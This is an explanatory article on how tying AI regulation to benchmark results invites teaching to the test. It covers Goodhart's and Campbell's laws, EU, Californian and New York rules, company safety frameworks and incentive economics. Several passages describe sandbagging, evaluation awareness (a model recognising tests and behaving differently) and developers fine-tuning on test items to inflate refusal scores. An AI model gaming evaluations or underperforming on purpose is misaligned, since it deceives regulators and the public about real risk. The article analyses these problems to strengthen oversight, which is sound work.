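# Teaching to the test when AI regulation is tied to benchmark results

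## What does teaching to the test mean for an AI model?

Teaching to the test means preparing for the questions on a particular test instead of building the knowledge or skill it should measure. The phrase comes from schools, where teachers under pressure to show good results drill students on the kinds of questions examiners usually ask. Developers of AI models now work under comparable pressure. They put each new model through assessments, which are any procedures that produce findings about a model. These include attacks by hired experts, trials with human volunteers, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Under some laws, and some policies that developers have made binding on themselves, a duty begins, ends or changes when a model gets a certain test result. Such a result, called a trigger, gives the developer a reason to care about the score for its own sake.

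### A test as a sample

A test score is useful only as evidence about something larger than the test. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008), by a Harvard specialist in educational measurement, contains the best-known illustration. A magazine wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words (Eduwonkette, 2008, "Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation", a column on Koretz's book), so the editor cannot ask about every word and picks 40. This works well as long as some applicants know the chosen words and others don't, because people who know more of the 40 generally know more of the rest.

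Now somebody teaches every applicant the 40 words at the door. Nearly all of them score high, so the editor can no longer tell who has the larger vocabulary. The 40 words are still a good choice, but the editor can no longer infer from them how many of the 11,000 an applicant knows. This is why Koretz holds that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, not of the test itself. Score inflation is his term for a rise in scores without a matching rise in the underlying proficiency. A test's domain is the whole range of tasks or situations that it samples and about which it should support a conclusion.

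The same thing can happen to a safety test. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a test consists of 1,000 harmful requests and the score is the share a model refuses. The domain is every harmful request a user might make, in any wording or language. A new model refuses 800 of the 1,000, or 80 percent. If the requests are a random sample of the domain and the developer has never seen them, 80 percent is also a fair estimate for the domain, give or take about 2.5 points of sampling error.

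The law, however, requires a score of 95 percent before release. The developer obtains the test requests, writes a refusal to each, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. The score rises to 97 percent, but refusals of requests outside the test rise only from 80 to 82 percent, because the model has mostly learned to react to the test's wording, such as its stock openings and common verbs. A user who rewrites the same request as a scene in a play gets much the same answer as before.

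Of the 17 points gained, 2 apply across the domain and 15 are inflation. A regulator who assumes the 97 percent score applies to the whole domain will believe that 3 in 100 harmful requests get through, when 18 do. The usual margin of error does not reveal this gap, because it accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, and at 97 percent it shrinks to about one point. The developer has still reported the result truthfully, since the model does refuse 970 of the 1,000 requests in the test.

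Statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, name the two quantities separately in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the choice of questions, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider universe. This is a useful correction to league tables, but it does not address the developer in the example. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists the statistical conditions for reading a score as performance on a task. The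 items must be representative, there must be enough of them, and the test must be independent of the test-taker. Training on the items destroys that independence, and a longer test of the same kind would not restore it if the developer could train on that one too.

A misleading score is not by itself proof of gaming, which means changing a score by methods that leave the underlying quality the same, or nearly so. The benchmark may also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the quality it claims to measure. Benchmarks for language models are often weak in this respect. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of 445 of them, in which more than half used a contested definition of what they claimed to measure or gave no definition, and slightly less than half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it.

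High stakes give people a reason to widen the gap between a test score and what the test is meant to measure. In *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll, because both leave out most of what they are meant to measure. The omission does little harm when little depends on the result, but once much depends on it, people concentrate on what is in the sample and neglect the rest. Koretz added that inflating scores requires knowing something about the coming test, such as its content, format or style. A public benchmark fully meets that condition because anyone can download its questions.

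### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two maxims from the 1970s generalise the point, and writers on AI often cite them as if they were one. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the first at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By then many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

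In his own later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. It still adds to the vocabulary example the point that a good track record doesn't protect a measure, because people compiled that record before anyone had a reason to influence the measure. A regulator will probably adopt a benchmark because high scores on it have so far gone with safe behaviour, but adopting it may break that connection. Goodhart also noted that authorities that have set a target like to report success, and may look away when they notice someone manipulating the result.

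The wording that most people know came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version extends the idea from monetary statistics to any measure, including examinations. It also drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it stronger than his evidence. A score that becomes a target may lose most of its meaning or only a little, and the mechanisms differ from case to case. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several of them.

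Campbell's law was about people and institutions from the start. Writing in 1976 about the evaluation of social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that when decisions depend more heavily on a quantitative indicator, people have stronger reasons to manipulate it, and the indicator does more to "distort and corrupt" the very activity it should keep track of. The problem is therefore one of degree, and it affects the work being measured as well as the indicator.

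Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote fits AI rather well. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal, and in a narrow sense they were right. If a law required a score of 95 percent on a named benchmark, a developer who trained on the 1,000 requests could say the same. But the developer's safety staff would have spent months on those requests instead of on attacks that nobody has listed yet. Economists have a formal model of this diversion of effort.

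### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Whether something counts as gaming a test depends on the test's purpose. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do it, such as whether it can break into a computer network when given good tools and many attempts. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do in ordinary use. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI includes offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities, and discriminatory bias and "lawlessness" among the propensities, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

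In safeguard tests, testers play the attacker and try to get past the protections around a capability, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes some tests that look for a general weakness, such as a form of prompt that gets past every protection, and others that cover one field, such as whether a model's protections keep it from helping someone create a new pathogen. If a model has extensive knowledge of pathogens, that is a bad capability test result from the public's point of view, but the model can still do well on a safeguard test if nobody manages to extract the knowledge.

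The boundaries are not sharp. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, says in its textbook that it separates capability from propensity for clarity, although the two overlap in practice. The refusal test in the example measures a tendency when the requests are plain, but it measures a safeguard when the testers disguise the requests to get past the refusals.

Capability test results depend on elicitation, the work that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code's requirement that signatories use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and can match what a malicious user could achieve. These methods include better prompts, more computing time per answer, fine-tuning, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan its steps and use tools.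 Allowing repeated attempts can also raise scores. Under a scoring convention called pass@5, a task counts as solved if any one of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30 percent chance of success at each attempt (an illustrative figure, with independent attempts), the same model scores 30 percent on a single try and about 83 percent on five.

CeSIA describes capability tests as setting an upper bound on what models can do when testers push them to their limits. That is the aim, but a particular score is closer to a lower bound, because other testers, or the same testers with more time, may bring out more. Heavy elicitation would spoil the result of a propensity test, which is meant to show what the model does without coaxing.

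### Pressure up and pressure down

When a high score gets a developer permission, the developer wants to raise the score. The refusal test works this way, as does most testing in schools, so the research on schools deals mainly with scores that are too high.

When a high score brings duties, the developer has a reason to keep the score low. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares the published policies of twelve developers. One common element is the capability threshold, a level at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. Suppose a policy requires expensive security once a model completes 60 percent of the tasks in a hacking test (again an illustrative number). A developer whose model completes 58 percent has little reason to look for a prompt that would raise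 the score to 65, and it can stay below the threshold without falsifying anything, simply by not looking further.

Pressure to lower a number has also distorted figures outside AI. Campbell cited studies of a publicised crackdown on crime under President Nixon, whose main effect was that police recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious classes. Ability tests differ from crime figures in that nobody can do well on a hard and unfamiliar test without the ability, though anybody can do badly. A high score on a capability test is therefore strong evidence of ability unless the answers have leaked, while a low score is only as reliable as the effort made to elicit the ability. On the refusal test, the high score is the one to doubt, because the result that needs checking is generally the one the developer hoped for.

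A developer may face both pressures with a single model. Customers pay for programming skill, and much of that skill is also useful for hacking, so a developer may want a high score on a programming benchmark and a score below the threshold on a hacking benchmark. This does not mean that any given developer acts on these pressures. Developers also have reasons to want accurate scores, since they have to answer to customers, and sometimes to courts, for what their models do after release.

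### The developer and the model

Just as a teacher may game a test or a pupil may cheat, both an AI developer and the model itself can distort a test score. A developer can train the model on the questions, choose easy ones or test half-heartedly. A model can change its score if it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. One provision of the EU code covers distortion by both developers and models. According to the Future of Life Institute, it requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during a test.

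Legal duties, and the penalties for evading them, fall on developers, so with triggers the developer's conduct matters most. The model's own conduct matters when it changes what a score means. Suppose the model in the refusal example had learned to recognise the style of safety tests and refused requests written in that style. A regulator who wrote 1,000 new requests in the same style would again find a refusal rate of about 97 percent and wrongly conclude that the improvement was real. This could happen without anyone at the developer intending it, because training on the wording of a test may be enough to teach a model what a test looks like.

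## Which AI rules make duties depend on test results?

Hardly any Western law makes duties depend on test results yet. AI rules differ widely in how closely they tie duties to tests. The most closely tied set a pass mark and bar developers from releasing a model that scores below it. China applies a rule of this kind to public chatbots. A looser rule uses test results to sort models into classes and puts heavier duties on developers of models in the stricter class. Other rules require developers to test their models and act on what they find, but let them choose the test and interpret the result. The loosest require developers only to publish what they do about risk, whatever their tests show.

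European and American lawmakers have mostly tied developers' duties only loosely to test results. These duties depend on how much computation went into a model, how much revenue its developer has, or what the developer itself concludes about the risk. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York on the most advanced models set a minimum benchmark score for release. The strongest worry about teaching to the test is therefore partly about rules that nobody has written yet. The existing rules still matter, because some of them leave room for scores to count for more and company policies already attach serious consequences to test findings.

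### How the EU sorts models

The AI Act puts extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger to public safety or society. Under *Article 51*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the article lists benchmarks among the tools for judging this. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the class, sometimes after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

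Article 51 does not specify what score counts as "high-impact". The passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* sets the threshold at the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it rises whenever someone releases a more capable one.

In practice, a model's classification depends mostly on a simpler number, the amount of computation used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of a word) in the training text. For example, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

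Calculating training compute doesn't require testing the model, so teaching to the test cannot change the result. But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold for the presumption. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the thresholds where necessary as algorithms and hardware improve, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could use that power to make classification depend much more on scores than it does now.

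Test results already matter when a provider disputes its classification. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, the Commission's guidelines let a provider above the compute threshold argue from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are sufficiently substantiated (EY, 2025). A provider making this argument benefits from low scores, and the main protection against half-hearted testing is that the Commission may reject the evidence.

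### Testing and acting on the result

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. The article sets no pass mark for these tests. The provider's other duties are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

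The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers should assess and limit a model's risks. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that has signed can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and specifies which levels it will accept under what conditions. It then tests the model, compares the findings with these levels and reports to the Commission's AI Office. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add protections, restrict the model or keep it off the market. A test finding can thus stop a release, although the provider itself decides which risks are acceptable and normally chooses the tests.

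Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the reasoning behind rules of this type. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If it succeeds, this triggers an action, such as holding back the release. If it fails, they conclude that the model is probably safe in this respect. That conclusion depends on three assumptions: the list covers the serious threats, any model that can do the real task can also do the proxy, and the testers tried hard enough. A developer that wants to avoid the trigger can weaken any of the three without changing the model. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators should make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and should halt development if outside experts find the justification inadequate.

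Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, including a refusal to give access for an evaluation, and not for a bad score as such. But a provider that chose convenient tests for its own report may now have its model evaluated with other tests that it did not choose.

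### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have fuller duties. They must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

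None of these duties begins or ends at a particular score. A company whose model did alarmingly well in a test of weapons knowledge would have to summarise its assessment, but SB 53 itself would not forbid the release. The law does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes into its framework that it will not release a model above a certain score without stronger protections, the state can enforce that commitment. This gives legal force to triggers that companies choose for themselves, so their lawyers have a reason to word them loosely. Anthropic, however, states in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the best-known company framework, that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

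New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes much the same duties on large developers. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within a shorter deadline of 72 hours. This act too lets developers choose the tests and thresholds.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Companies wrote such rules before legislators did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU Act and both state laws. Anthropic set out capability levels and the protections each required in the first version of its policy in 2023, and committed to pausing if it could not put those protections in place in time.

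Anthropic has since loosened the connection between tests and consequences. In October 2024 it stopped specifying the decisive evaluations in advance because, it wrote in the policy's change log, fixed tests might miss new risks or set off the trigger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. From then on Anthropic had to make a case that a model was far enough from a threshold. By February 2026 that case had become hard to make for the threshold on automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its page of policy updates that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which suggests that avoiding duties was not its only interest.

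Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed later the same month. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.4, of July 2026, describes the thresholds in words, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic promises to delay its own work only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research. In that case, the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes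 it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risk, and the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally see the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's share of the risk small. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

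They have used this power on the triggers themselves, changing the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did before. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective training ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it 81-fold (9 × 9). Suppose, for illustration, that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and that AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years at threefold make ninefold, but under the July wording the model has not crossed the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before.

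Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. That is fair, but the example shows that the same model, with the same test results, can fall on either side of a threshold depending on a sentence that the company can revise. Outsiders can see each revision in the public change log, but they cannot easily tell whether the company made it because the old wording was poor or because its models were getting close to the threshold.

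### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties duties more closely to scores. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified what they are.

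Every model that the framework covers first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, then weighs the results alongside other evidence. The scores are formally only evidence, but if they are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend nothing further. If they are above, it can recommend safeguards or ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts. OpenAI also chooses the tests, and a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that the framework contains almost nothing about them.

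The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, appoints its members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

In 2025, OpenAI changed how the framework's findings affect release decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The clause on rivals is narrower than that summary suggests, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its protections remain stronger than the rival's. The same test result can still lead to different duties depending on what a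 competitor has done.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the framework's Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September, making Astra the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level. The company reached this conclusion against its own interest, partly through its own tests, which counts against the view that developers will always find a way to keep their models below the threshold.

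However, the rule was unfinished. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra. OpenAI presented that month's changes as strengthening its safeguards, but it was revising the trigger while a model was near or past it, which it could not do with a statute.

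### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Who runs the test | Who chooses the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (sorting into classes) | Training above 10²⁵ operations, high-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision | The model enters the systemic-risk class | Nobody, for the compute presumption; usually the provider, if it contests the class | The provider offers evidence and the Commission judges it |
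| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (test and act) | Membership of the systemic-risk class; under the Code, also the provider's own risk levels | The provider must test and reduce risk; under the Code it holds back a model whose risk it finds unacceptable | The provider, often with outside evaluators | The provider, within the state of the art |
| Commission's enforcement powers (test and act) | Doubts about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | The Commission can demand changes or withdrawal, and fine breaches | The Commission or its experts | The Commission |
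| California, SB 53 (publish) | Training above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | The developer publishes its framework and assessments, follows the framework and reports incidents | The developer | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 (publish) | Size of model and developer | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | The developer | The developer |
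| Anthropic's policy (test and act, voluntary) | A finding by its leadership that a model crosses a threshold described in words | A published risk analysis; delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic, sometimes with outside parties | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework (test and act, voluntary) | A High or Critical finding, informed by indicative scores | Safeguards before release; for Critical, during development too | OpenAI, sometimes with outside parties | OpenAI |

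## Why would stakes distort a developer's effort?

A developer has limited staff, computing power and time before a release, so work on one safety problem usually leaves less for others. If a law ties a penalty or permission to the result of one test, the developer will probably move effort towards that test. Whether the public gains depends on how much new work the test prompts and how much work it takes away from problems that no test covers.

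### The multitask model

The standard analysis of this trade-off is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their results. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task, so stronger rewards produced more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, only some of which the employer could measure. One example was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to abandon curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the exam.

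In the model, an agent (the teacher, or here the developer) divides effort between tasks. Each further unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before. A principal (the school, or here the regulator) benefits from all the effort but sees only a signal, such as a test score, which reflects effort on the measured task plus random noise. The principal ties a reward to that signal. The agent then works on each task up to the point where the burden of one more unit of effort would equal the reward it brings.

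If the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the agent's time, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The principal cannot reward unmeasured work directly, so it can encourage that work only by weakening the reward for measured work. If work on one task makes the other easier, a stronger reward for the measured task increases effort on both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without being paid for results. Teachers, for instance, would teach some higher-order thinking anyway. The assumption is unnecessary in a model with a single task but important in one with several, because rewarding one task can only draw effort away from another if the agent was already working on it.

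### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer puts effort e₁ into safety work that improves a test result and e₂ into safety work that no test covers. Its total cost is e₁²/2 + e₂²/2 + 0.5·e₁·e₂. Because of the last term, each unit of one kind of work adds 0.5 to the cost of a further unit of the other. Each unit of either kind earns the developer a private return of 1, because safer products please customers and prevent lawsuits. The law adds a stake, b, to the return on each unit of tested work.

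The developer stops when the next unit of each kind costs as much as it returns:

e₁ + 0.5·e₂ = 1 + b

e₂ + 0.5·e₁ = 1

Solving the two equations gives e₁ = (2 + 4b)/3 for tested work and e₂ = (2 − 2b)/3 for untested work, when the stake b is at most 1. For every unit of tested work that the stake adds, the developer drops half a unit of untested work.

| Stake (b) | Tested work (e₁) | Untested work (e₂) | Sum | Weaker of the two | Product |
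|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

Total effort rises by half as the stake goes from 0 to 1. If safety is the sum of the two kinds of work, the test makes the public safer. If safety is only as good as the weaker of the two, the test makes the public less safe at every stake, and at a stake of 1 it eliminates the protection the developer would have provided without it. An intermediate case is that safety is the product of the two, so each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. A small stake then improves safety, a stake of 0.5 leaves it where it started, and a stake of 1 reduces it to zero.

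Even when safety is simply the sum of tested and untested work, the stake should be lower than the value of the tested work. Suppose each unit of safety work is worth V to the public beyond the developer's own return, and the test has no noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a best stake of V/2, because each unit of tested work displaces half a unit of equally valuable untested work. If untested work is worth more than twice as much as tested work, the formula gives a negative stake, and the regulator would do better to attach no reward to the test.

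Unlike this steady reward, a legal threshold benefits a developer only for crossing a line. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, Gibbons (2001) points out that a bonus for reaching a target gives no reason to keep working once the target is met, and cites studies of sales quotas and similar schemes that fit this prediction. If a law requires a refusal rate of 95 percent, a developer at 94 gains a lot from one more point. A developer at 97 gains nothing from another, and one at 60 may decide the target is out of reach. Developers just below the line therefore have the most at stake and the strongest reason to neglect everything else.

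### Which AI risks add up?

Many everyday harms are additive, so reducing one reduces the total. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice less often, fewer people are harmed, even if its legal advice is as poor as before. Attaching stakes to a test of medical advice could therefore do some good, despite drawing effort away from legal advice.

Deliberate misuse is different because the attacker chooses the route. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask in English, then in another language, then in the form of a play, and needs only one attempt to work. If the test covers plain English requests, further work on those does little to stop someone who will try the others too. The weaker of the developer's two efforts, on tested and untested routes, is then a better guide to safety than their sum. But when protections come in sequence, such as a trained refusal followed by a filter that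 checks the answer, the attacker has to get past both, so a strong filter can make up for a weak refusal.

The thresholds in company frameworks mostly concern weapons and hacking, so the weakest-link case deserves more weight there than for ordinary errors. Taken literally, the weakest-link case is probably too pessimistic, because some attackers give up after a few attempts. Closing the most obvious route therefore has some value even if others remain open.

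Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a strict version of the weakest-link result with the example of a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because even a tiny bonus would lead the builder to put all his attention into speed. The result is this extreme because an hour spent on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. In the worked example the two tasks are weaker substitutes, so untested work falls to zero only when the stake reaches 1.

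Commercial building contracts, by contrast, often include incentives for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial jobs are more standardised, so buyers can also specify and monitor quality. By the same reasoning, attaching high stakes to one AI test does less damage if other tests cover most of what it leaves out.

### Distortion and noise

Work by the economist George Baker shows that a regulator needs more from a test than little random error and scores that have closely followed real safety in the past. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) found that rewards based on something other than the principal's actual goal generally fail to produce the best effort, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which comes from noise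 in the measure, and its distortion, which comes from the gap between the work that raises the measure and the work that serves the goal.

Gibbons sets out a simple version that fits the refusal test well. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a developer can raise its score in two ways. A unit of general safety training adds one point to both the score and real safety. A unit of drilling on the test's wording adds two points to the score and nothing to real safety. The cost of each is half the square of the effort put into it, and effort on one doesn't change the cost of the other.

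If the developer earns b for each point of score, it will do b units of training and 2b units of drilling. The score rises by 5b and safety by b, so four-fifths of the gain is inflation at any stake. If a point of safety is worth 1 to the public, the best stake is the sum of each activity's effect on safety times its effect on the score, divided by the sum of the squared effects on the score. That is (1×1 + 0×2)/(1² + 2²), or 0.2, and the public benefit minus the developer's costs is then 0.1. If drilling were impossible, the best stake would be 1 and the net benefit 0.5. A regulator that overlooked drilling and set the stake at 1 would cause a net loss of 1.5, because the developer would spend 2 on drilling alone. The calculation doesn't involve noise, so reducing the test's sampling error would not make drilling less profitable.

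A strong past correlation between a measure and its goal can also mislead. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting profits and its company's share price may move together because booms and recessions affect both, yet a manager paid on profits will still neglect long-term investment. Safety scores and safe behaviour might likewise have improved together because newer models are better at following instructions of every kind. In that case, a regulator could learn little from the correlation about what happens when a developer works on the score alone.

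### Four versions of Goodhart's law

The multitask model covers one way a measure can fail when people rely on it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four such ways, some of which can occur without misdirected effort. They call anyone who uses a measure to steer a system a "regulator", which includes a developer choosing between its own models.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score is partly quality and partly noise, so picking the highest score also selects for favourable noise. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 80 percent of all harmful requests, and tests them on 1,000 requests. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4 percent on average, but only about 80 percent on a new set. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

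Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which people learned to trust it. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among AI models that refuse between 50 and 90 percent of harmful requests, a higher refusal rate may well mean a safer model. But a model that refuses 99.9 percent may do so by refusing every question that mentions a poison, including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

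Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's action breaks the link between measure and goal. Suppose high scores on a safety benchmark have come from careful developers, who also monitor their products and fix faults quickly. A regulator that wants everyone to reach the same level hands out a training set that raises the score. Other developers use it in good faith and pass, but they don't acquire the careful habits that made the score informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give a school example, in which a teacher weakens the correlation between pupils' scores on two tests by training them in general test-taking skills.

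Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A developer that fine-tunes its model on the 1,000 test requests to obtain a release permit does something similar. An adversary can also deliberately exploit the other Goodhart mechanisms, for example by training 20 versions and reporting only the one that happened to score highest.

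Legal stakes mainly increase the adversarial kind, because they give developers a goal of their own: to pass. The other kinds can mislead a regulator even if every developer is honest.

### Do safety efforts compete?

In the worked example, untested work falls because of the 0.5 in the cost formula. If that number were zero, the stake would increase tested work and leave untested work unchanged. If it were −0.5, each kind of work would make the other easier. The developer would then do 2 units of each without a stake, and 3.33 units of tested work and 2.67 of untested work with a stake of 1.

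Preparing for a test could either support a developer's other safety work or compete with it. A training method that teaches a model to recognise harmful intent in any wording would raise the test score and improve behaviour outside the test. Tools built for a required assessment might also help researchers look for other problems. But drilling a model on particular test requests mostly takes time away from other safety work. How strongly the tasks compete therefore depends partly on how the developer prepares, and a tight deadline favours whatever raises the score soonest.

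A developer could also reduce the competition between tested and untested work by giving them to separate teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and attach strong rewards only to the first. An AI company might have a compliance team that prepares for required tests and a research team that nobody judges by test scores. This works only if the research team's budget is protected. Both teams need computing power and the attention of the same executives, who may favour the compliance team when a release depends on a test.

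### Does untested safety pay?

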